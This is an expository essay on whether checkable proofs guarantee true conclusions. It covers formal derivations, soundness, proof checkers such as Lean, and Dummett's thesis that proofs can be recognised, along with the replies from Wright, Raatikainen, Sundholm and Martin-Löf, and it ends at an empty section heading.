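# Do checkable proofs guarantee truth? Recognising a proof and believing its conclusion

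## What it means to check a proof and to conclude that its result is true

A mathematical proof is an argument that establishes a statement, and checking a proof means confirming that every step follows. For most of history, only people could do this. Logicians then worked out how to write proofs in steps so small that checking them takes no mathematical insight, and programs called proof checkers can now do it. Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, is one of the most widely used. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the language's design as a small trusted checker combined with an untrusted search. A person, a search program or an AI system can find a proof by any means, because only the checker has to be reliable.

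Before proof-checking programs were in common use, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the logician Georg Kreisel held that anyone who understands a mathematical statement can tell whether a given candidate is a proof of it. We call this thesis recognisability. Even if it is right and a program can do the recognising, whether a proof that passes the check must have a true conclusion depends on what "proof", "check" and "true" mean.

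### Formal systems and derivations

A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, some axioms and some rules of inference. An axiom is a formula that one may write down without argument. A rule lets one write down a new formula given certain earlier ones. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, lets one write B given A and "if A then B". A derivation is a finite list of formulas in which each is either an axiom or comes from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula in the list is a theorem of the system, and all of these terms are defined without reference to truth.

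Logicians also require that one algorithm can decide whether a given formula is an axiom, and another can decide whether a given step applies a rule correctly. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, that an algorithm can decide whether any finite list of formulas is a derivation. It tests each line against the axioms and the earlier lines. Since the list is finite, the procedure always stops with a yes or a no. A property that a mechanical procedure can settle in every case, as here, is called a decidable predicate. There can even be infinitely many axioms, as in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, where an algorithm can recognise an axiom by its shape.

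Finding a derivation is much harder than checking one. One can go through all possible derivations in order of length, looking for one that ends in the formula A. If A is a theorem, the search eventually succeeds. If it is not, the search runs forever, and the searcher never learns that A is not a theorem. If the system were complete, meaning that it derived either each statement or its negation, one could wait to see which of the two turned up. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic. No other mechanical method works for sufficiently strong systems either, though one does exist for some weak systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber therefore warns against confusing a test for being a proof, which strong systems have, with a test for being a theorem, which they usually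 lack.

Mathematicians ordinarily use "proof" to mean something less formal than a derivation. The proofs in journals mix prose with symbols, skip steps a trained reader can fill in, and fairly often contain small mistakes. They are also much shorter than derivations. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) compared the informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and similar objects under addition, with its version in Lean. The informal proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations.

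A bad proof that there is no largest prime, from the same paper, shows that a theorem can have a derivation even when a given proof of it is wrong. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M, therefore M is prime, and M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. The inference that M is prime fails for N = 5, where M is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean will still accept a derivation of the theorem, because the argument can be easily corrected (M must have some prime factor larger than N). So a derivation supports the theorem, but not necessarily the argument that somebody had in mind for it. Pelc (2014) makes the same distinction in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, although he doubts that derivations can add much to our confidence in practice.

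A system is sound when everything derivable in it is true, and consistent when it never derives both a statement and its negation. A sound system is consistent because truths do not contradict one another, but a consistent system may derive falsehoods. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem provides examples. A consistent system F with enough arithmetic cannot derive the statement that F is consistent, so adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. L.E.J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism, had already made the general point in a 1923 lecture, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008). He said that an incorrect theory stays incorrect even if no contradiction can refute it, just as a criminal policy stays criminal even if no court can stop it.

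The usual argument for soundness goes rule by rule, and *what is a formal proof* (2016) has a worked case. Suppose one has derived "A or B", has derived C on the assumption A, and has derived C on the assumption B. The rule called or-elimination then allows C outright. If the three inputs are in order, either A is true or B is true, and C is true either way. Do the same for every other rule, add that the axioms are true, and it follows that every derivation, however long, ends in a truth. (The argument relies on the very use of "or" that it sets out to justify, so its force as a reason for belief is open to dispute.)

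### A faultless check of a false conclusion

Take a system whose formulas all have the form "n is even", where n is a whole number. It has one axiom, "1 is even", and one rule: from "n is even", write "n+2 is even". A derivation in it looks like this:

1. 1 is even (the axiom).
2. 3 is even (from line 1, by the rule with n = 1).
3. 5 is even (from line 2, by the rule with n = 3).

A short program can check this list. It checks that line 1 matches the axiom and that lines 2 and 3 each add 2 to the number above, and then accepts the list. This result is correct because the list is a derivation, even though its conclusion, that 5 is even, is false.

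The error comes from the axiom "1 is even", not from the rule, since adding 2 to an even number always gives an even number. The system's theorems are exactly the sentences "n is even" for n = 1, 3, 5 and so on, all of which are false. The system is still consistent, because its language cannot express negation. A second checker, or a guarantee that the first has no bugs, would only confirm that each derivation is a proof in the system.

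Working proof checkers behave in the same way. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and it cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. In an example in The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, the user declares a falsehood as an axiom, and Lean then accepts a one-line proof that 2 = 5. Lean does have a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can check whether the theorem relies on any beyond the three standard ones.

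Suppose a reader of the toy system takes "even" to mean odd. The axiom is then true and the rule still preserves truth, so every theorem is true. The symbols and the check have not changed. So a system is sound or unsound only under an interpretation, and the checker works on the symbols alone.

### Three steps from acceptance to belief

Someone who believes a claim because a checker accepted it has taken three steps.

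1. From acceptance by the checker to a correct derivation. This assumes that the program applies the rules properly, that the machine runs the program properly, and that nobody has tampered with the result.
2. From the derivation to the truth of the formal sentence. This assumes that the system is sound. It is the step that fails in the toy example.
3. From the formal sentence to the claim intended. This assumes that the sentence, with all the definitions it relies on, means what its reader takes it to mean.

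Writers on the subject do not always consider all three. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separates the formal question of whether a file contains a derivation, which a machine can answer, from the informal question of whether the theorem has the meaning claimed for it. No machine can answer the second question, because the claimed meaning is not written in a formal language. He starts by supposing that the reader already believes the logic to be consistent and appropriate, and so assumes the step from derivation to truth. That step depends mainly on the logic being appropriate, because the toy system would pass a test of consistency alone.

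Pelc gives five conditions under which a computer's verdict on a derivation should lead us to believe the theorem: we believe the axioms, we trust the rules not to lower our confidence, the program is correct, the hardware is correct, and the technical assistant who reports the verdict is honest. The first two together amount to soundness, and the other three concern the check itself. None of the five requires the formal sentence to mean what its author intended.

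The strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* is to rebuild a suspect proof in isolation and compare the resulting theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Even then, according to the manual, some assumptions remain. The logic must be sound, the kernel (the core of the checker) must implement it correctly, the comparison tool and the isolation must work, and the trusted statement must be free of human error and misleading presentation.

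DeDeo and Duede recall an early attempt to prove quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about pairs of prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. It turned out that no number met the formal definition of "prime", so the theorem was true only because it applied to nothing. The derivation was correct and its conclusion was true, but they showed nothing about actual primes.

### Truth as correspondence and truth as proof

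Most readers will so far have taken "true" to mean that a statement describes the mathematical facts correctly, whether or not anyone could ever prove it. Raatikainen, in *Conceptions of truth in intuitionism*, describes this as correspondence with a mind-independent realm of mathematical objects. Intuitionists instead explain truth through proof, so that a statement is true when a proof of it exists. The difference seldom shows in daily work because mathematicians follow two principles, which Kennedy notes in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*: what has a proof is true, and nothing counts as a theorem without one.

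An account of truth based on proof must explain what a proof of a statement is without appealing to truth. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting gave such an explanation in the early 1930s, and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a similar one. Logicians now call it the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov (BHK) explanation, though the K at first stood for Kreisel. It explains each logical word separately.

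- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, offered as evidence for the whole.
- A proof of "if A then B" is a construction, roughly a method, that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a construction that would turn any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction, which itself has no proof.
- A proof of "all x are P" is a construction that yields, for each object in the domain, a proof that it is P.
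- A proof of "some x is P" is a particular object together with a proof that it is P.

The BHK clauses require more than classical logic does. On the correspondence view, "A or not A" holds for every A because the facts settle whether A is true. Under the BHK clause for "or", asserting "A or not A" requires a proof or a refutation of A, and nobody has either for an unsolved problem. Brouwer's example in 1955 was Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have since proved.

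"Proof" in these clauses does not mean derivation in a particular formal system. Dean and Kurokawa (2016), in *Kreisel's Theory of Constructions, the Kreisel-Goodman Paradox, and the Second Clause*, report that it is conventional to say so explicitly and to treat proof and construction as primitive notions. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a good reason not to identify proof with derivation in one system. Any consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements undecided that another system can settle, so equating truth with derivability in one system would make truth depend on the choice of system.

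The word "proof" is also ambiguous. Sundholm (1994), in *Existence, Proof and Truth-Making*, distinguishes the act by which a mathematician comes to know a theorem, the written trace of that act, and the mathematical object that makes the theorem true. For Heyting's example of a proposition, "Euler's constant is rational", the object would be a pair of integers whose ratio is that constant. When truth is understood as the existence of a proof, "proof" means the object, but a referee or a program has only the trace to check.

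The "existence" of a proof is also ambiguous. Raatikainen shows that intuitionists have wavered between "A has been proved" and "A is provable in principle", and he adapts an example from the logician Dag Prawitz that makes the first reading hard to accept. It sounds right that if somebody has a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), then somebody knows a great deal about prime numbers. But if "true" meant "proved", it would follow that if there are infinitely many twin primes, then somebody knows a great deal about prime numbers, which does not sound right.

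On either notion of truth, a derivation alone does not establish that its conclusion is true. On the correspondence view, one still has to ask whether the conclusion is true, and inferring that it is from the derivation requires a sound system. On the intuitionist view, the truth of A consists in there being a proof of A, so one has to ask whether the derivation amounts to a proof. The three-line toy derivation that 5 is even does not, because a proof would have to produce a whole number k with 2k = 5, and there is none.

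Intuitionists care so much about recognisability for a related reason. Dean and Kurokawa cite the philosopher Scott Weinstein's argument that the BHK account reduces the truth of any mathematical sentence, however complicated, to a simple statement of the form "c is a proof of A", which we can understand much as we understand "The Liberty Bell is made of brass". The reduction is supposed to work because the proof relation, which holds between a proof and what it proves, is decidable. If we could not tell whether c was a proof of A, the reduction would replace one obscure statement with another.

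In the best-known form of Dummett's view, the truth of a mathematical statement consists in the existence of a proof, and we can recognise a proof when we see one. Critics reply that recognising a proof is an act that somebody performs at a particular time and can get wrong. Others regard a successful check as empirical evidence for the conclusion. This evidence is often very strong, but when a machine does the checking, it depends, as Pollack admits, on what we know about the physical world.

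## Dummett's case that a proof can always be recognised

Michael Dummett (1925–2011) came to intuitionism through the philosophy of language. Brouwer had described proofs as constructions in the mind of the individual mathematician, which words convey only imperfectly. Dummett accepted much of Brouwer's logic but thought this account of proof badly wrong. Van Atten (2026), in *On distance and proximity between Dummett and Brouwer*, quotes Dummett's valedictory lecture, where he said that mathematical constructions are perfectly communicable, so that any mathematician can carry out what another has discovered. A proof is therefore public, and anyone who understands the statement ought to be able to recognise a proof of it.

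Dummett hoped to settle whether numbers, the past or the physical world are independent of us by first working out what it is to understand statements about them. He called this approach "bottom-up". In *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, Gaifman (1996) questions whether it can work.

### The argument from use

Dummett took from Wittgenstein's later work the idea that meaning is use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* explains this as the view that knowing what a word means is being able to use it correctly.

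1. Understanding a statement means knowing what it means, and this knowledge must be able to show in what a speaker does. Otherwise two people could agree in every use of a sentence and still mean different things by it, and nobody could have taught either of them the difference.
2. Suppose that understanding a statement consisted in knowing what would make it true, even where no evidence could ever reveal whether it was true. Nothing a speaker did could show this knowledge, because the speaker could never respond to the fact in question.
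3. Speakers can show that they respond correctly to evidence, and in mathematics the evidence that establishes a statement is a proof. So to understand a mathematical statement is to be able to recognise a proof of it.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A speaker can show that they understand "28 is the sum of two primes" by producing 5 and 23. A realist believes that mathematical facts hold whether or not we can discover them, and so thinks the conjecture could be true simply because each of these infinitely many even numbers is such a sum, even if there is no proof to find. Dummett challenges the realist to name something a speaker could do that would show they understand this possibility. Testing more even numbers shows only that the speaker understands the individual cases.

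In a passage that van Atten quotes from the 1976 essay "What is a Theory of Meaning? (II)", Dummett wrote that we must explain truth "in terms of our capacity to recognize statements as true". He applied the same standard to properties in his textbook *Elements of Intuitionism* (1977). A condition on numbers is definite when we know, for any number, what would count as a proof that the number satisfies it.

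Dummett needs proofs to be recognisable. If people were sometimes unable to tell whether something in front of them was a proof of A, the condition that there is a proof of A could hold without anyone being able to detect it. Step 2 would then be an objection to his own account of meaning as much as to the realist's.

Kreisel had a more technical reason for the same thesis. Sundholm (1983), in *Constructions, Proofs and the Meaning of Logical Constants*, quotes a 1962 paper in which Kreisel, while setting up a formal theory of constructions, adopted "the basic intuitionistic idealization that we recognize a proof when we see one". Kreisel concluded that for each statement A there is a function that gives 0 for every construction that proves A and 1 for every other construction. He later told Sundholm that one of his main motives was that a routine calculation can check derivations in a formal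 system once they are coded as numbers. That fact is about derivations in one system, whereas Dummett made a claim about proofs in general. Kreisel called his principle an idealization, so he was not reporting how well mathematicians actually recognise proofs. Dummett, whom Sundholm describes as a firm advocate of the view that the proof relation is decidable, defended this view in works from 1963 to 1980.

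### Truth as the existence of a proof

If understanding A is the ability to recognise a proof of A, then it is natural to say that A is true when there is a proof of it. A genuine proof of A then guarantees that A is true, since the truth of A requires nothing more. This also makes it possible to reduce truth to checkable facts, as Weinstein (1983) describes in *The intended interpretation of intuitionistic logic*.

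Dummett (1978), in *The Philosophical Basis of Intuitionistic Logic*, gave an argument that suggests c is already a proof before anybody checks it. He considered a computation that will settle whether a particular number has a certain property. Each step has a fixed outcome and no outside circumstance could affect the result, so it is hard to deny that the final outcome is fixed too, and that the statement that the number has the property is already true or false. If the proof relation is decidable, the same reasoning applies to "c is a proof of A", and whoever checks c discovers something that was already the case. Van Atten objects that the reasoning works only for procedures that uncover existing facts. Brouwer thought that carrying out a construction brings the mathematical fact into being, which would leave nothing to uncover beforehand. Dummett's argument therefore assumes what Brouwer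 denied, though this does not show that its conclusion is false.

As with derivations, recognising a proof is different from finding one. Dummett holds that we can tell whether a supposed proof of Goldbach's conjecture is genuine when we are shown one, but this gives us no method for settling the conjecture. The word "decidable" can obscure this difference. The appendix *Decidability*, in a 2002 book on Dummett, explains that he calls a statement decidable when we can guarantee to prove or disprove it. That includes any statement for which we have a mechanical method and any that somebody has already proved, even if the proof took great ingenuity. So "c is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture" can be decidable for every c while the conjecture itself is not.

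Dummett's account therefore affects logic. Suppose we can derive R from Goldbach's conjecture and also from its negation. A classical mathematician concludes R, since either the conjecture or its negation must be true. An intuitionist has to wait for a proof or a disproof of the conjecture. Intuitionists can say only that they have no guarantee of settling it. They cannot say that it might have neither a proof nor a disproof because, as Raatikainen explains, a proof that a statement is unprovable already counts as a proof of its negation.

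### Canonical proofs and demonstrations

The BHK clauses require more than mathematicians normally supply. Under the clause for "or", a proof of "10,001 is prime or composite" must prove either that 10,001 is prime or that it is composite. Yet we can assert the statement before doing any arithmetic, because we know that dividing 10,001 by every number from 2 to 100 would settle which it is. (It is composite, since it equals 73 × 137.) Dummett calls a proof that follows the clauses directly a canonical proof. A demonstration is an effective means of getting a canonical proof, at least in principle. Most published proofs are demonstrations. To recognise one, a reader must see that the method would produce a canonical proof if somebody carried it out.

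Raatikainen explains that if truth means that we actually have a proof, Dummett saw a problem whether the proof must be canonical or can be just a demonstration. If truth requires a canonical proof, deduction could never extend our knowledge. A valid inference leads from truths to truths, so we would need a canonical proof of the conclusion before drawing it. If a demonstration is enough, then "10,001 is prime or composite" is true before anybody does the division, although neither "10,001 is prime" nor "10,001 is composite" is true at that point.

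Dummett changed his mind several times about what makes a mathematical statement true. In 1963 and 1973 he held that true statements are those we have actually proved. By 1998 he held that a statement is true if we have a means of obtaining a proof, whether or not we realise it. On this view 10,001 was composite before anyone divided it. Raatikainen still objects. Suppose Bob conjectures H, which the methods of his time cannot settle, and a later generation proves it by a new method. Dummett's definition implies that H was not true when Bob conjectured it, which seems wrong.

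Prawitz avoids this by saying that proofs exist timelessly, whether or not anyone finds them. Dummett thought that this would lead back to realism, because if proofs exist in that way, it is hard to deny that a proof of A either exists or does not, and so that A is either true or false. The disagreement matters less for someone who has a proof in hand, since on all these views a statement with a genuine canonical proof is true. The views differ about the truth of statements that nobody has proved yet.

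It is also hard to say exactly what a canonical proof is. Dummett used formal derivations in normal form to explain the notion. Roughly, these are derivations without detours, such as introducing a logical word and then immediately eliminating it. *Proof and canonical proof* (1997) argues that formalisation is unsuitable for explaining canonical proof and offers an account that does not rely on it. Dummett's own view of Gödel's theorem gives some reason to worry about relying on formal systems here.

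### Why no formal system contains all the proofs

In *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem*, Dummett (1963) rejected a simple explanation of recognisability, on which recognising a proof means checking it against a fixed list of axioms and rules. For any formal system S for arithmetic whose axioms and rules are intuitively correct, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence U of S which amounts to the statement that no number codes a derivation of U in S. If S is consistent, U has no derivation in S. Dummett added that we can still recognise U as true.

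Wright (1994), in *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*, sets out how this recognition is supposed to work. We first prove, inside S, that if S is consistent, then U. We then argue that S is sound, and therefore consistent, because its axioms are true. It follows that U is true. If we add U to S as a new axiom, we get a stronger system with an unprovable sentence of its own, and we can repeat the argument as often as we like.

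That creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks that meaning is use. If every systematic description of how we use arithmetical statements leaves out some that we can recognise as true, our understanding seems to go beyond any description of use. Dummett answered that the concept of a ground for asserting something about all numbers is indefinitely extensible. From any definite description of such grounds, we can construct a more inclusive one by a general principle that refers back to the first. He considered the concept inherently vague, but one we still show in use. Brouwer had a similar thought as a student. Van Atten found a remark in Brouwer's notebooks that the collection of mathematical theorems is countable but never finished.

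Wright doubts that we really recognise U as true. A demonstration in the full sense should give someone with no prior opinion a reason to accept its conclusion, but the consistency argument begins by assuming that the axioms are true. Before anyone found the contradictions in naive set theory, its supporters could have given the same argument for its consistency. Wright thinks it may be more accurate to say that whoever trusts S is already committed to U, and that Gödel's construction reveals this commitment. He also questions whether the grounds themselves are indefinitely extensible. Even if the argument for U works every time, we can describe this kind of ground once and for all, although we can always extend a mechanically generated list of proofs. The weaker conclusion that such lists can always be extended is enough for recognisability, because it rules out the idea that recognising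 a proof means looking it up in one fixed system.

A. W. Moore (1998), in *More on "the philosophical significance of Gödel's theorem"*, thinks that Dummett had less to worry about in the first place, because the idea that meaning is use does not require us to capture all the truths of arithmetic. Gheorghiu (2026), in *On the Concept of Arithmetic Consequence*, points in a similar direction. He defines a relation called support, under which the inference rules of a theory support "all numbers are F" when they support every instance. Peano arithmetic then supports the statement of its own consistency, which it cannot derive. This result depends on keeping to the small vocabulary of arithmetic, because support and derivability coincide when the language has enough spare names. But a universal statement has infinitely many instances, so a reader cannot confirm support by going through a finite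 list of steps. The result shows how the rules we use could determine more than we can derive, but not that we can recognise what they determine.

Raatikainen argues that Gödel's theorem refutes the claim that a proof can always be recognised. To recognise a proof, one must recognise that its axioms are acceptable and its steps correct. If a mechanical procedure could pick out the acceptable axioms, some formal system would contain all proofs in arithmetic and, by Gödel's theorem, some truth would have no proof. Intuitionists cannot allow that, since they hold that truth is provability. Even a non-mechanical definition of "acceptable axiom" in the language of arithmetic would lead to the same problem. So the acceptable axioms would have to form a collection at least as complex as the classical truths of arithmetic, and it is hard to believe that anybody can always tell what belongs to it.

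Dummett would agree that the procedure cannot be mechanical. He could also reply that judging one proposed axiom does not require a definition that covers all of them. This reply is fair, but it removes much of what made recognisability plausible. Recognising a proof was clearest when it meant going through a finite list and comparing each line with known rules. A program can check the steps this way. For the axioms, Dummett would have to rely on a human ability that no program fully reproduces. Wright notes that this is close to the conclusion of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine.

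### Recognisable in principle

Some proofs are too long for any person to read, so Dummett has to say that we can always recognise a proof "in principle". Wright suggests that we can do something in principle if some finite extension of our actual powers would let us do it in practice. By this definition, we can in principle check a derivation with a trillion lines, since a person with more time and a better memory could follow it. But no finite extension of our powers would let us test Goldbach's conjecture by going through all the even numbers, so Dummett can accept the definition without conceding realism.

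Very long proofs make the first step of the argument from use harder to defend. Dummett began with what speakers can show in practice, and nobody can show an ability to follow a proof of a trillion lines. A critic may ask why we should credit people with this ability but not with a grasp of truths beyond all proof. The best answer is probably that following a very long proof means repeating many times what people demonstrably do with short ones.

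Intuitionists could not simply drop the clause anyway. The philosopher Peter Pagin argues that if proofs had to be recognisable with our actual capacities, the standard intuitionistic explanations of the logical words would fail. For example, if a proof of A and a proof of B are each just short enough for a person to take in, the pair of them, which should be a proof of "A and B", may be too long.

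Raatikainen asks what kind of possibility "provable in principle" involves. Physical possibility is too narrow, because it would make mathematical truth depend on how much time and material there is. Logical possibility is too wide, because logic alone rules out neither a proof of Goldbach's conjecture nor a proof of its negation, so both would count as true. Mathematical possibility seems about right, but it apparently means consistency with the mathematical truths, and truth was what intuitionists wanted to explain. Wright's definition avoids some of these problems by starting from abilities we already have, but it fits recognising a given proof better than discovering a new one, since more time and memory do not obviously supply a new idea.

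### Truths that nobody will ever know

Pagin also uses an argument known as Fitch's paradox to pose a dilemma for intuitionists. Consider the statement "p, and nobody will ever know that p". It is common sense that some statements of this form are true. For example, there is a true answer to the question of how many hairs Julius Caesar had on a certain morning, and presumably nobody will ever know it. But nobody could know the whole statement, because knowing its first half would make its second half false. So if every truth has a proof that someone could recognise, and recognising a proof gives knowledge, no statement of this form can be true. Intuitionists must either reject common sense here or give up the idea that a statement can be true only if it could be verified.

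Anti-realists might respond by still equating truth with the existence of a proof while denying that proofs must be recognisable, even in principle. Pagin replies that this removes their advantage over realists. Displaying a grasp of a proof that nobody could recognise is just as hard as displaying a grasp of a fact that nobody could discover, so Dummett's argument from use would count against both positions.

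An intuitionist can also question the logic. The paradox refutes "p, and nobody will ever know that p". In intuitionistic logic it follows only that if p is true, then it is not the case that nobody will ever know it, which is weaker than saying that somebody will. It is doubtful that this is weak enough to satisfy common sense. The problem is smaller in mathematics, because "nobody will ever know that p" is about people's future knowledge and so is not a mathematical claim. Someone who holds Dummett's view only for purely mathematical statements can set the example aside.

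### Realist answers to the argument from use

Christopher Peacocke accepts that understanding must show in use but denies that this favours proof over truth. On Wright's account of Peacocke's proposal, someone who judges that all natural numbers have property F takes on an infinite family of commitments: that 0 is F, that 1 is F, and so on. They show their understanding by being ready to withdraw the judgement if, for instance, they learn that 17 is not F. The judgement is true if all the commitments hold, and they could all hold even if nobody can prove that they do.

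Wright is not convinced that this establishes realism, because one could agree that the commitments fix what the statement means and still deny that we can conceive of them all holding undetectably. He allows that the proposal conflicts with constructivism. If people can show that they understand Goldbach's conjecture by how they would react to a counterexample, they need not have any idea what a proof of it would look like. The third step of Dummett's argument then fails, whether or not the second succeeds. This seems to be the most serious objection considered here, because mathematicians do use unproved conjectures in the way it describes.

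Rejecting realism also does not require rejecting classical logic. Wright, in *Dummett and Revisionism*, points out that one can deny that truth goes beyond what we can verify and still find an interpretation under which the classical laws hold. For formal theories, he describes an interpretation that uses only models in which we can decide whether any given sentence holds, and counts a sentence as true if it holds in all of them. "A or not A" is then always true, even when A holds in some of the models and fails in others. Van Atten quotes Dummett himself as saying that he had tried to stay agnostic between realism and anti-realism, and had argued only that the usual justifications of realism were inadequate.

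### What proof assistants add to the dispute

Dummett's call to adopt intuitionistic logic had little effect on mathematicians in his lifetime. In *What can we mean?*, Restall (2024) returns to it because proof assistants such as Lean and Agda have brought constructive reasoning into wider use. In the core of both, a proof is a function that takes grounds for the premises and returns a ground for the conclusion, much as in the BHK clauses. Users can add classical principles such as excluded middle as extra assumptions.

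If a proof that some number has a property is constructive, a reader can extract from it a method for finding such a number, but a classical proof may offer no such method. The classical proof of the intermediate value theorem, for example, shows that a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between, but it may leave us unable to find the place. The theorem in its usual form has no general constructive proof.

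Restall compares proof assistants with calculators. If a calculator gives a solution to x = x + 1, the answer is wrong in Peano arithmetic, where no number is its own successor, but right in a theory of cardinal numbers, where adding one thing to an infinite collection doesn't change its size. We have to know which theory the calculator follows to know what its output means. Similarly, when Lean accepts a proof that uses excluded middle, whether it has accepted a proof in Dummett's sense depends on the standard the reader applies.

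Restall thinks both standards make sense. In constructive mathematics, an assertion needs a positive ground. In much other reasoning, people treat a question as having two possible answers and accept one once they have ruled out the other. Restall says Dummett does this himself in a late book, where he twice asserts something by calling it "undeniable". People can also reason classically without believing in realism. A constructivist can translate "A or B" as "not both not A and not B", and under such a translation classical arithmetic becomes part of constructive arithmetic. Proof assistants therefore give Dummett's logic a practical use but do not support his argument for it, and using one with a constructive core does not make someone an anti-realist.

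### Statements that further evidence can overturn

Dummett wanted his account to extend beyond mathematics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought disputes about the reality of physical objects should take the same form as the dispute about numbers, but with an account of what counts as sufficient evidence for statements about them. But such evidence is almost always defeasible, meaning further evidence can overturn it. For example, wet streets are a good reason to believe it has rained, until one learns that a cleaning lorry has just gone by.

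Wright concludes that the truth of an ordinary factual statement cannot consist in our having a justification for it. Whatever makes a statement true must continue to do so no matter what else we learn, but new information can defeat our justification for an ordinary factual statement. Proofs are supposed to be different, since nothing we learn later can stop a genuine proof from being a proof. Wright later suggested superassertibility as a replacement for proof when dealing with ordinary factual statements. A statement is superassertible if we can obtain a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any new information.

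This reconnects truth with justification, but it creates a problem that Dummett did not face in mathematics. Someone who has a justification cannot tell just by examining it that it will survive everything anyone might later discover. The claim that a certain mathematician or program has checked a proof correctly is also an ordinary factual statement, so our evidence for it is defeasible even if the proof is not.

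## The reply that recognising a proof is an act that can go wrong

The logicians Göran Sundholm, Per Martin-Löf and Dag Prawitz agree with Dummett that a mathematical statement is true when there is a proof of it. But if recognising a proof is something a person does on a particular occasion, the person can make a mistake, so the link between truth and proof does not guarantee that anyone's verdict is correct.

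Heyting had already said something close to this in a 1930 address at Königsberg, which Sundholm quotes. He said that to assert a proposition is to register the empirical fact that somebody has found the construction it requires, not to put forward a further proposition. Writing out a theorem in full therefore means reporting that a mathematician has carried out a certain construction, and a mathematician can report this in good faith and be wrong.

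### Three senses of "construction"

Sundholm worked out his view at Utrecht in 1980, in almost daily discussions with the logician Michael Beeson, according to his afterword, *Demonstrations versus proofs*. Sundholm argues that "construction" can mean the process of constructing something, the object it produces, or the process treated as an object. In baking, these would be the act of baking, the cake, and the recipe, which records the process in a form that people can store and discuss.

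The ambiguity matters because Sundholm thinks that one argument for treating proofs as mathematical objects uses "construction" in two senses. Heyting held that proofs are constructions, and it is natural to call constructions mathematical objects, so proofs seem to be mathematical objects too. If we also recognise a proof when we see one, then "c is a proof of A" starts to look like "7 divides 21", a decidable relation between two mathematical objects and so another fact for mathematics to establish. On Sundholm's view, however, the proofs through which we learn that something is true are processes, whereas the constructions that count as mathematical objects are the results of processes.

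His example is the implication from "A and B" to A. Under the BHK clauses, a proof of this implication is a function that turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of A.

1. Suppose x is a proof of "A and B".
2. Then x is a pair, and its first member, p(x), is a proof of A.
3. So the function that takes x to p(x) turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of A. This conclusion no longer depends on the supposition in line 1.

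The object is the function, which logicians write as λx.p(x). The act is the reasoning that shows the function has the required property. By itself the function gives nobody a reason to believe anything. The function that returns the second member of a pair is an equally good function, but it yields a proof of B, and we need the reasoning in line 2 to see which of the two to use. In a later remark that Piccolomini d'Aragona (2025) quotes in *Sundholm's explanation of meaning*, Sundholm says that, as far as knowledge is concerned, proof-objects are "no more forcing" than contour integrals.

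Sundholm finds two natural readings of "we recognise a proof when we see one". On the first, once we have taken in a process of construction, we understand it as a proof of some proposition. On the second, when we see an object as the result of a process, we understand from how it arose that it is of the right sort. On both readings, we recognise the proof by following the process. Neither implies that we could tell by looking at an arbitrary object whether it proves A, or that people who believe they have followed a process always have.

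A program can test Goldbach's conjecture by taking an even number greater than 2 and trying pairs of primes until it finds two that add up to that number. If the conjecture is true, the program always succeeds, so it is a method that yields, for each such number, a proof that the number is the sum of two primes. But nobody can tell from reading the program whether the conjecture is true.

Dummett saw this danger in the case of implication. He stipulated that a construction is a proof of "if A then B" only if we can recognise that it turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and Kreisel's formal theory has a similar extra clause. Sundholm (1994), in *Vestiges of Realism*, replies that implication needs no special treatment, because we must be able to recognise the proofs of any proposition. We can do so, he says, because of the way the act of construction presents the object to us.

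### Truth of a proposition and evidence of a judgement

Martin-Löf developed Heyting's ideas into constructive type theory, a formal language for writing down both propositions and their proof-objects. His 1983 Siena lectures, published as *On the meaning of logical constants* (Martin-Löf, 1996), already distinguish the truth of a proposition from the evidence of a judgement. The distinction also appears in the title of his 1985 talk, *Truth of a proposition, evidence of a judgement, validity of a proof* (1987). A proposition, such as that every map can be coloured with four colours, can be true, while a judgement, in which somebody holds a proposition to be true, can be evident.

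Martin-Löf insists that a judgement is always evident to somebody, never in itself, just as whatever is known is known by somebody. So a person gains the right to affirm A by knowing that A is true, and the truth of A alone is not enough. He uses this to explain Brouwer's puzzling remark that there are no unexperienced truths. Martin-Löf takes Brouwer to have meant judgements, since no judgement is evident before somebody has seen that it is. The remark would be wrong about propositions, because some true propositions have proofs that people will only find later.

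In his Geneva lecture *Are the Objects of Propositional Attitudes Propositions*, Martin-Löf (2003) adds a third item between the proposition A and the assertion of it, the content "A is true". Someone who begins a proof with "Suppose that the square root of 2 is rational" supposes that this is true, but does not suppose that anybody knows it. So there must be something that one can suppose, hope or fear as well as assert. He explains this content by what a person needs in order to have the right to judge A true, which is either a canonical proof of A or a method for producing one.

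### What a machine can decide and what it leaves to insight

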